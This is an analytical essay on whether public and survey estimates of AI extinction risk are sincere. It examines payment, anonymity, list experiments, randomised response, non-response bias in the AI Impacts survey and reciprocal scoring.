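Researchers can avoid disputes over which answer is correct by paying for predictions that come true. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) used this method to test belief in the claim that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election because of fraud. In late November 2020, they asked 1,049 people, nearly all of them Republicans, who would be president on January 21. They then offered each person a choice of two tickets for a $100 draw, one that could win if Trump was president on that date and one that could win if Joe Biden was. Among Republicans, 26.6% predicted Trump, but only 20.9% chose the Trump ticket. About a fifth of those who predicted a Trump presidency therefore dropped the prediction when a chance at $100 depended on it.

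In July 2021 they repeated the test with a rumour that Trump would return to office by the end of August. This time they randomly assigned people to a plain question or a choice of tickets for a $500 draw. Among Republicans, 14.9% endorsed the rumour in the plain version and 14.5% in the paid one. With nearly 4,900 people in the survey, a ticket was worth only about ten cents, but the November tickets were worth about the same and had changed some answers.

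A larger individual payment in 2025 gave much the same result. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Graham in which more than 2,800 Americans predicted economic statistics that the government had not yet released. Some of them could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, and this reduction was small enough to be due to chance. The paid group spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, so the money did motivate them, but it didn't make their answers much less partisan. Graham told Dolan that about 40% of published estimates in this field find no effect.

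These bets come closest to what a test on AI would need, because nobody knows the answer in advance. But a choice between tickets with equal prizes wouldn't work for AI risk, because it shows only whether someone thinks an event is more likely than not. A pessimist who puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% would both choose the ticket for survival. Unequal prizes can separate them. If one ticket pays $900 when some event happens and the other pays $100 when it doesn't, the first is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance above 10%. This would work only for an event after which people could still collect their winnings.

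Graham and Yair also found that people can sincerely hold the same belief with different levels of confidence. About half of those who endorsed the fraud claim firmly accepted it, and the other half thought it was probably true.

### Named and anonymous forecasters

Economic forecasters resemble AI researchers more closely than partisan voters do, because their forecasts affect their careers. Economists have two main theories of how career concerns distort published forecasts, and they predict opposite distortions.

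One theory predicts that forecasters will herd. Suppose a forecaster privately puts the chance of a recession at 60%, while every rival is publicly forecasting growth. A correct recession forecast would raise the forecaster's reputation by 1 unit, and an incorrect one would lower it by 3. A correct growth forecast would leave it unchanged, and an incorrect one would lower it by only half a unit, because clients forgive a mistake that the whole profession made. The expected change in reputation is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for forecasting a recession and 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3 for forecasting growth, so the forecaster does better by hiding the belief.

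The other theory predicts that forecasters will exaggerate when the rewards go to whoever is most accurate. Suppose 20 forecasters all believe there is a 70% chance that growth will be 2% and a 30% chance that it will be 3%. If all of them say 2%, each has a 3.5% chance of winning the prize. A forecaster who switches to 3% has a 30% chance of winning alone. Others will follow until 14 are saying 2% and six are saying 3%, when everyone has a 5% chance. A reader would then think the forecasters disagreed, even though all 20 hold the same belief.

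David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum proposed a model of this kind in 1999 and compared it with 20 years of forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that names its forecasters. How far forecasters strayed from the consensus varied by type of firm, in a pattern consistent with how much each type gains from publicity. Owen Lamont's 2002 study of Business Week's survey, which also printed names, found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate predictions as they became older and more established. Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia looked for the same pattern in the bank's own survey, which publishes individual forecasts without names, and didn't find it.

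We would expect that contrast if attaching names to forecasts causes the distortion, but nobody assigned forecasters to the surveys at random. The surveys had different members and rules, and those differences could have contributed to the contrast. Anonymity may also have less effect than it seems to. A forecaster who already sells one set of numbers to clients can send the same numbers to the anonymous survey, which saves work and avoids holding two views at once. Someone who has been quoted for years as putting p(doom) at 20% may well enter 20% on an anonymous form for the same reason.

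Both theories could apply to AI risk, since a young academic may herd while a commentator competing for attention may exaggerate. That is another reason to compare named and anonymous answers separately for each group.

### Hiding the answer from the researcher

Even when a survey is published without names, respondents have to trust whoever collects the answers. Staff at an AI company might reasonably worry that a job title and a few demographic details would identify them. Two techniques address this by preventing even the researcher, in most cases, from knowing what a particular person thinks.

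In a *list experiment*, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A random half see an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with it. Graham and Yair gave 1,943 people a list of four statements about the 2020 election, such as "I voted in the election" and "I did not know where to vote". Another 1,926 saw the same four plus the claim that Biden won only because of voter fraud. The first group agreed with 1.17 statements on average and the second with 1.46. Before rounding, the difference is 0.28, so about 28% of people agreed with the fraud claim.

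Among Republicans alone, the list gave an estimate of 52.7%. When Graham and Yair put the same statement directly to a separate random group, 55.0% of Republicans agreed. The difference is only 2.3 points, but its standard error was 5 points, even with more than 2,000 Republicans in the survey. Hiding the answer could plausibly have lowered agreement by as much as 12 points or raised it by as much as 7. If it lowered agreement by 12 points, about a fifth of the Republicans who agreed openly would have been posturing.

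Careless answers can also distort the estimate. In the group with four statements, 55 people agreed with all of them, which meant claiming both that they had voted and that they hadn't known where to vote. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five, so half of them would appear to hold the belief in the added statement. If a tenth of respondents did that, they would add 5 percentage points to the estimate for a belief that nobody held.

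*Randomised response* adds chance to each answer instead. In a common version, respondents roll a die in private. They say "no" on a one, "yes" on a six, and tell the truth on anything else. A "yes" doesn't reveal a respondent's true answer, since the die may have forced it. If 40% of respondents say "yes", about 16.7 percentage points come from people who rolled a six, and the other 23.3 come from the two-thirds who answered truthfully. The estimated share whose true answer is "yes" is 23.3 divided by 0.667, or 35%.

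Researchers have rarely been able to check these methods against the truth. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro did so in Mississippi, using the official count from a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure. When they asked people directly, too few admitted to having voted against the measure. List experiments came closer to the real result, and randomised response came closer still. But Leslie John and colleagues found that randomised response can produce lower estimates than a direct question, and sometimes impossible negative ones. People with nothing to hide dislike saying "yes" just because a die roll requires it, so they say "no" instead.

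The Mississippi voters had something to conceal from an interviewer, but partisans who want to show support for their side may not want to hide their answers, so secrecy may not make them more sincere. Malka and Adelman describe an experiment in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Trump's in 2017 and asked which crowd was larger. The photographs made the answer obvious, yet 15% of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. No employer or neighbour was going to see those answers, so some people seem to posture for a researcher, or for themselves.

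### Applying the methods to AI risk

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to named and anonymous versions of a question about AI risk, or to paid and unpaid ones. The effects of anonymity and payment on answers about AI risk therefore have to be inferred from experiments on voters and economists.

The inference is weakest for payment. Payment has worked most clearly on dull questions with an official answer, and the question of AI extinction is neither dull nor checkable. Some schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, are designed to reward honesty without an answer key. For people who have built a career on one side of the AI debate, a closer comparison is questions about COVID-19 or the 2020 election, where payment changed few answers. If payment also changed few answers about AI, the reason could be sincere belief, stubborn loyalty or payments that were too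 small.

Anonymity is easier than payment to apply to AI risk because it doesn't require a known outcome, but these anonymous methods need many respondents. The list experiment's estimate for Republicans had a standard error of 4.4 points with about 1,600 of them in its two groups. With 200 safety researchers and similar answers, the margin of error would be about 25 points either way, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes. Randomised response would reduce it to about 10 points. Both methods also need a yes-or-no statement, such as "I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone", so they can't measure anyone's actual probability.

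Comparing named and anonymous answers directly would be simpler. Suppose 50% of a group say publicly that the risk is above 10%, but only 40% would say so anonymously. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 400 people to answer each version of the survey. They could find that many machine learning researchers, but it would be much harder to find that many people who work full time on AI safety, whom critics most often accuse of exaggerating.

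Such a test could also check for a kind of posturing that neither money nor secrecy addresses. People sometimes use a survey question to express an opinion the survey doesn't ask about. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may give a high p(doom) to register disapproval, and someone who fears heavy regulation may give a low one. With one or two extra questions, researchers could ask a random half of respondents about the companies and regulation first, then see whether their risk estimates differ from everyone else's. When Graham and Yair tried this with election fraud, by first letting people say that electing Biden was the wrong decision, Republican belief in the fraud claim hardly changed.

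## Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

Most claims about what AI researchers privately think of extinction rest on one source, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. For the 2023 round, they collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They had working email addresses for 18,459 people and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

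The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It did name some of the organisers and link to earlier rounds, so recipients could have found out more. In a pilot, the team offered one small group $50 and another group nothing. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. Unlike the payments in the experiments on partisans, which rewarded accuracy, this one was the same whatever answers a researcher gave.

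### What the survey promised and asked

The paper's only statement about confidentiality is that the team told recipients the results "would be anonymized". That promise covers publication, so it is weaker than a promise that nobody will know who said what. Each invitee received a private link by email. The team later looked up public information about the careers of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and checked whether such characteristics correlated with respondents' answers. So the team could evidently connect people to their answers, at least during the analysis. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also thanks hundreds of participants who agreed to be named.

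This promise was probably enough for a researcher worried about an employer or a journalist. It was less reassuring for anyone who cared what the organisers thought. The survey's funders included Open Philanthropy (the donor now called Coefficient Giving), and a respondent who knew that could have guessed which answers would interest the funders.

Every respondent was asked about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that such machines will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each was also asked one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

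| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Share saying 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third question describes one way the event in the second could happen, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording evidently affects the answer by several percentage points. The phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" adds another uncertainty. Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster.

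The results of the 2024 round don't seem to have appeared. Grace's FAQ, published in October 2025, still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 round as its benchmark for human experts. The best evidence on what AI researchers say in private is therefore three years old.

### Who didn't answer

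*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. Because 85% of the invited researchers didn't answer, this bias could distort the result more than any insincere answers.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions in 2023 and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. If many researchers who share Dietterich's view also declined, the published medians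 are too high.

In the FAQ, Grace first replies that few people could have done what Dietterich did. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could see only three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

About 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If the 492 people who left the survey had all done so because they found the subject absurd, and would all have answered 0%, including them would lower that share to 49% and the median to just below 5%. Most of them probably left for more ordinary reasons, so the real effect should be much smaller. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished.

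The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey are a bigger problem. The median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if fewer than 49% of non-respondents put the chance at 5% or more, compared with 58% of respondents. That difference isn't large, so the claim that *most* AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction could easily be wrong. The claim that a great many do is much safer, because even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to say 5% or more, a third of all the invited researchers would say it.

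Grace gives several reasons to think that the difference is small. One is that the vague invitation gave people little to react to. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism, and response rates barely changed. Grace acknowledges that this wasn't a controlled experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too. In 2024, the invitation included a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

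Grace and colleagues also found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees in general. This supports a guess by Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, who ignored the invitation and told Scientific American that busy senior people would be under-represented. But 59% of the highly cited respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, almost the same share as in the whole sample. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median probability of extinction, 10%, so their under-representation would bias the result downwards.

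### People who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"). These people probably didn't take the survey to warn the world about AI. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal".

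This largely rules out the possibility that the median was 5% because worried researchers were more likely to respond. It is also some evidence of sincerity, because people who have barely considered a question have no public position to defend and little reason to posture. But it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection that researchers who had thought about extinction and dismissed it may have refused to take part, because comparing two groups of respondents provides no information about people who didn't respond.

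Relying on people with no stake in the debate also has a drawback. Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject has no settled probability to report. They have to make one up on the spot, and their answer can then depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### How format changes small probabilities

Ezra Karger and colleagues showed this in 2023, in a survey of American college graduates that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest. Respondents who were asked in the usual way for the probability that AI would cause human extinction gave a median answer of about 5%. Other respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

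Grace makes four points in reply. First, someone whose real guess was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Second, many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were garbled versions of tiny numbers too. Third, only one study has found the effect, in people with less mathematical training than AI researchers, and nobody has shown that the lower numbers are more reliable. Fourth, people who have thought more about AI give higher estimates, though they have presumably come across other rare events in the meantime.

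The second and fourth points are good ones. The first assumes that people have a precise number in mind and round it. They may instead have only a feeling, such as "unlikely but not ridiculous", which they translate into whatever scale they are given. 5% is a natural translation on a percentage scale, and one in several million might be natural after reading about lightning. The graduates, the AI researchers as a whole and the researchers who had hardly thought about AI all had a median of 5% when asked in percentages, which is some evidence for this.

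But the low answers could equally be an artefact of the new format, which changed both the examples and the scale. An example such as lightning may lead people to think of AI as another freak accident. An answer of 1 in 15 million isn't more honest than 5% just because it is smaller. A change of format can move estimates far more than fear of embarrassment is likely to. Comparing what researchers say in public with what they say in a survey therefore can't show whether they are posturing unless both questions use the same wording and scale.

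### Surveys that ask something else

In late 2025, results from a team at University College London seemed to contradict the AI Impacts survey. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues had asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, a member of the team, sorted the answers by hand and reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of 3,718 responses named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Karanam called this "a clear corrective" to media hype about extinction.

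The two results are compatible. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 95% chance that it will fill the internet with false information. If each names one main worry, all 100 could name false information. A survey of main worries would show no concern about extinction, while a survey of probabilities would show a median of 5%. The AI Impacts respondents did hold both views. When asked about eleven possible problems, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other problem.

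How answers were classified also affects the figure. Karanam counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from extinction, although the AI Impacts question groups severe disempowerment with extinction. Adding all three categories would give at most about 8%. Non-response could matter more here, because by AI Impacts' account only 4% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted took part. Still, the open question avoids part of Dietterich's complaint, because it doesn't mention extinction and so can't suggest the idea to respondents.

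Answers to agree-or-disagree questions are just as hard to convert into probabilities. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. The survey collected no personal information, which is a stronger guarantee of anonymity than AI Impacts gave. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements. Since a risk can be both exaggerated and worth worrying about, agreement with the first statement is weak evidence of pessimism.

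Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. It is just as plausible that the scepticism comes first, because people who find a subject unconvincing don't read much about it. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, many of them from a fellowship programme that Field had also attended. Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

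A newer survey's figures sound much more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned in late 2025, judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. But "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people worldwide) or $100 billion in financial losses, so a firm sceptic about extinction could accept every estimate. The experts also answered in three rounds. Participants in such surveys usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, which lets them conform in a way that a single anonymous questionnaire doesn't.

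### Does anonymity raise estimates?

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, suspected that people who study AI risk were giving lower estimates in public than they believed, to avoid seeming strange. To check, he sent a short anonymous survey to researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 people answered. Respondents gave a median estimate of 30%, and a mean of 40%, for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Their median estimate was 20% for the chance of the same outcome resulting from too little technical safety research.

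A reader who had collected about fifteen published estimates of AI risk found that these answers would rank about fourth highest, as one would expect if Bensinger's suspicion were right. But other anonymous surveys, including the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey and a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, had produced notably lower answers to roughly similar questions.

The result hardest to reconcile with Bensinger's comes from a survey of 75 people that other researchers ran at about the same time, at an overlapping set of organisations. Respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. The question covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, so the answers should have been higher than in Bensinger's survey, but they were lower. Both surveys were anonymous, so anonymity can't explain the difference.

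The people who ran the two surveys, and others who joined the online discussion, proposed several explanations:

- *Who answered.* Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The mean answer from MIRI staff was 80%. Removing those five would lower Bensinger's overall mean only from 40% to 35%, though some of the 17 people who gave no affiliation may have worked at MIRI too.
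- *The answer scale.* Bensinger asked for a number. The other survey gave a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal.
- *The wording.* A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", although the surveyors meant nearly the same thing. Some people may have read the second phrase as extinction alone.
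- *The surveyor.* Respondents knew that Bensinger thought the risk was high, and some had followed an online discussion about it. They may have anchored on those views or wanted to please.
- *Chance.* With 44 and 75 respondents who disagreed widely among themselves, some difference between the surveys was to be expected.

The first explanation accounts for only part of the difference, and nobody can distinguish between the others without another survey. Two anonymous surveys of similar people had medians 20 percentage points apart, so a gap of that size between anonymous and public estimates wouldn't show that people had been holding back in public.

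Bensinger also gave reasons why the published estimates might be low even if nobody had misstated a belief. A scientist sounds more alarmist when warning of a large risk than a small one. People with high estimates may also worry more about causing a panic, or expect more demands to justify themselves, so they may say nothing and leave the optimists to publish numbers. In that case, an anonymous survey would get higher answers because it reached different people, not because the same people were more candid.

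There is also a little direct testimony that candour varies. One participant in the discussion said they had unintentionally given uncharacteristically low estimates in two conversations with people who might be put off by high numbers, and noticed afterwards. The estimates were of how soon transformative AI would arrive, not of the risk. The same person recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest answers even in an anonymous 2020 survey, but said they gave them anyway.

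The AI Impacts survey allows another rough check, because between its 2022 and 2023 rounds the *Statement on AI Risk* made it much more respectable to worry about extinction. If embarrassment had been lowering even confidential estimates, those estimates should have risen. Instead, the share of respondents who put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. The 2023 round drew on more venues and had fewer drop-outs, so the two rounds aren't fully comparable, but the comparison gives no sign that researchers had been hiding high estimates in 2022.

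### Safety researchers in private

Narayanan and Kapoor raised the opposite suspicion, that safety researchers exaggerate in public to show commitment to the cause. A survey from February 2026 offers some evidence on this. Before the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

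The organisers published only the answers of the 59 people who consented. Suppose, for illustration, that another 20 had refused. If all 20 had given low answers, the overall median would be between 14% and 25%, and if all had given high ones, it would be between 25% and 50%. The direction of the bias is unclear, because people might refuse either for fear of looking extreme with a high number or for fear of disappointing colleagues with a low one.

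These answers at least make it hard to believe that safety leaders say 20% in public and think 1% in private. Even the lowest of the three medians for safety researchers, from the second survey in 2021, was 10%. But respondents could still be posturing for the colleagues who run a survey, even if it omits names. The answers also don't show that the respondents are right or that they represent experts in general. People who think the risk is negligible mostly don't work on reducing it, and critics complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing their outlook. As in the AI Impacts survey, the question combined different outcomes. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad".

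An anonymous poll at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much results can depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of people who had come to hear Soares discuss the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The poll used one of the AI Impacts questions but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer was between 40% and 60% before the talk and between 60% and 80% afterwards. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%.

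Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may feel pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymity reduces this pressure but can't eliminate it. The answer scale may also have contributed. The lowest of its seven ranges was "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was 4% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million.

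### Asking researchers to predict each other

Anonymity can protect people who hold an unpopular opinion, but some may misjudge which opinions are unpopular. If most researchers who worry about extinction believe that almost none of their colleagues do, they have a reason to keep quiet. Their silence then makes the worry look rare to everyone else. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Survey designers can detect it by asking each person for their own view and for an estimate of the share of their colleagues who hold it.

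The NLP Community Metasurvey polled 327 researchers in 2022 who worked in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

Suppose respondents had answered the second question by predicting, on average, that 15% would agree. Those who agreed would have thought they were a small minority when they were more than a third, and publishing both numbers together might have made them more willing to speak up. If the average prediction had been 60%, the sceptics would have felt outnumbered instead. An average close to 36% would suggest that researchers roughly knew their colleagues' views, and that anyone who kept quiet had some other reason.

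However, non-response bias can make respondents appear to misjudge their colleagues' views when they haven't. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 people in the target population. If only 20% of that population agreed with the statement, but people who agreed were keener to take part, respondents who predicted 20% would be right about their field yet appear to have underestimated their colleagues' concern by 16 points.

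The 2023 AI Impacts survey offers weak evidence that AI researchers misjudge each other. Of the 671 researchers asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Yet most of the survey's respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Those who blamed misunderstandings may have been thinking of the general public's concerns rather than their colleagues', so the result is inconclusive. A better question would ask researchers to predict the median answer to the extinction question. The organisers would know that median within weeks, so they could pay the people whose predictions came closest.

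## Scoring forecasters against one another

Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction, but an organiser can learn within days what other forecasters think. *Reciprocal scoring*, a form of peer scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting those views. The organiser divides forecasters into two separate teams, asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and pays a prize that shrinks with the square of the error. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that will resolve too late or never, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. Because the organiser pays the prize before any extinction, the forecasters' incentives don't depend on what money would be worth afterwards.

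A forecaster wins by predicting what the other team will say, and that team may be wrong. The hope is that if the other team is careful and wants the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to look for the truth.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same number and nothing otherwise. If Anna and Bob agree on a number, Charlie should give it too, even if it is 0. Agreement on any of the three numbers is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change their answer, and 0 takes the least work. The organiser can't reject the lazy answers, because they don't know that 500 million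 is the careful one.

Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, and expect anyone who does it to arrive at the same number. Then only a forecast of 500 million can win, so if the prize is large enough, Bob and Charlie will do the modelling too. They don't need to know which of the others always does the work, and the argument still holds with a million forecasters.

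Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which a forecaster cares partly about the truth, with weight *a*, and partly about the prize, with weight *b*. The forecaster's best report is

(*a* × own estimate + *b* × expected average of the others) / (*a* + *b*)

If forecasters think that everyone's evidence, including their own, is imperfect but unbiased, then their own estimate is also their best guess of the others' average, so their best report is the honest one. A larger prize then makes them work harder without distorting what they report. Both results depend on forecasters not suspecting the others of bias.

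### Reasons to report something else

Karger and colleagues list laziness as one of four ways the method can fail. To counter it, they propose recruiting people who value their reputation for rigour, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges award prizes for the best written reasoning.

Forecasters may also hold back what only they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 peer-scoring schemes, gives the example of a game in which two players win if they put the same label on a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make private knowledge rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that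 all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This argument doesn't apply to a confidential test result at an AI company, which 50 outsiders are no more likely to find than one. An employee who had seen an alarming result would score better by forecasting as if it didn't exist.

Friends on opposite teams could agree on a number in advance. Organisers can make this harder by hiding team assignments and using more than two teams. But people can also coordinate without talking. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which players of a simple, repeated peer-scoring game soon settled on false answers that paid better than true ones. People paid a fixed fee answered more truthfully. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth in it took no effort, so peer scoring may work better in a forecasting contest.

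The remaining problem is that forecasters may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. This is the most serious of the four problems when people are suspected of posturing on the question. Karger and colleagues think that forecasters won't copy the bias if they know the other team has a strong record of accuracy. They therefore recommend using *superforecasters*, people who have been among the most accurate in tournaments on short-run questions.

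### When everyone expects 5%

Suppose that everyone on both teams privately puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20%, but expects everyone else to say 5%, perhaps because that is the median in the best-known survey. The organiser gives each person $100 and deducts $100 times the squared difference between their answer and the other team's median. Someone who reports 5% expects to keep the full $100, while someone who reports 20% expects to lose $2.25 (0.15² × $100). This reverses the incentive under the Brier rule for an ordinary event, where someone who believed 20% would expect to earn $2.25 less by saying 5% than by saying 20%.

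Both medians are 5%, and everyone wins the full prize. The organiser sees two independent teams in perfect agreement and cannot tell this from a case in which everyone really believed 5%.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching the answers they expect from others, whether high or low. If everyone expected the others to say 20%, then 20% would win, and a sceptic in a group known for its pessimism would have a reason to overstate the risk. People's best guide to what others will say is often what those others have said in public, so public positions can influence answers that are meant to reveal private beliefs.

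Forecasters who also care about the truth will compromise. If they give the truth a weight of 1 and the prize a weight of 4, the formula above gives (1 × 20% + 4 × 5%) / 5, or 8%. If the organiser publishes that median and repeats the exercise, people will expect 8% and report 10.4%, and over many rounds the reports will approach 20%. Forecasters who care only about the prize will keep reporting 5% in every round. A larger prize encourages more effort but also makes the distortion worse. With a weight of 9 on the prize, for example, the first report is 6.5% instead of 8%.

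Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge most of these problems in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They write that the method works only if each team assumes the other is "playing a purely epistemic game", that is, seeking only the truth. They imagine forecasters who decide that the other team is made up of China hawks obsessed with biological war, and simply mirror that obsession. They also call it critical that forecasters don't know the other side's prior views, and warn that agreement between teams may only reflect shared misconceptions. On AI risk, many experts have published their views, and each side has theories about the other's motives.

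### Tests on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues' 2021 paper includes a randomised test of whether reciprocal scoring makes people forecast carefully. In early June 2021, 1,284 people from the survey site Prolific forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the oil price. That total excludes 195 others who failed checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of 17 superforecasters. The control group's five prizes went to people drawn at random.

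The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations above or below the control group's average error. Lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few people made very large errors, which raised the average.

| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
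| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the central forecasts, the reciprocal scoring group did as well as the Brier group, and both clearly beat the control group. On a second measure, which also uses people's forecasts for the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles, the Brier group did somewhat better (*p* = 0.03).

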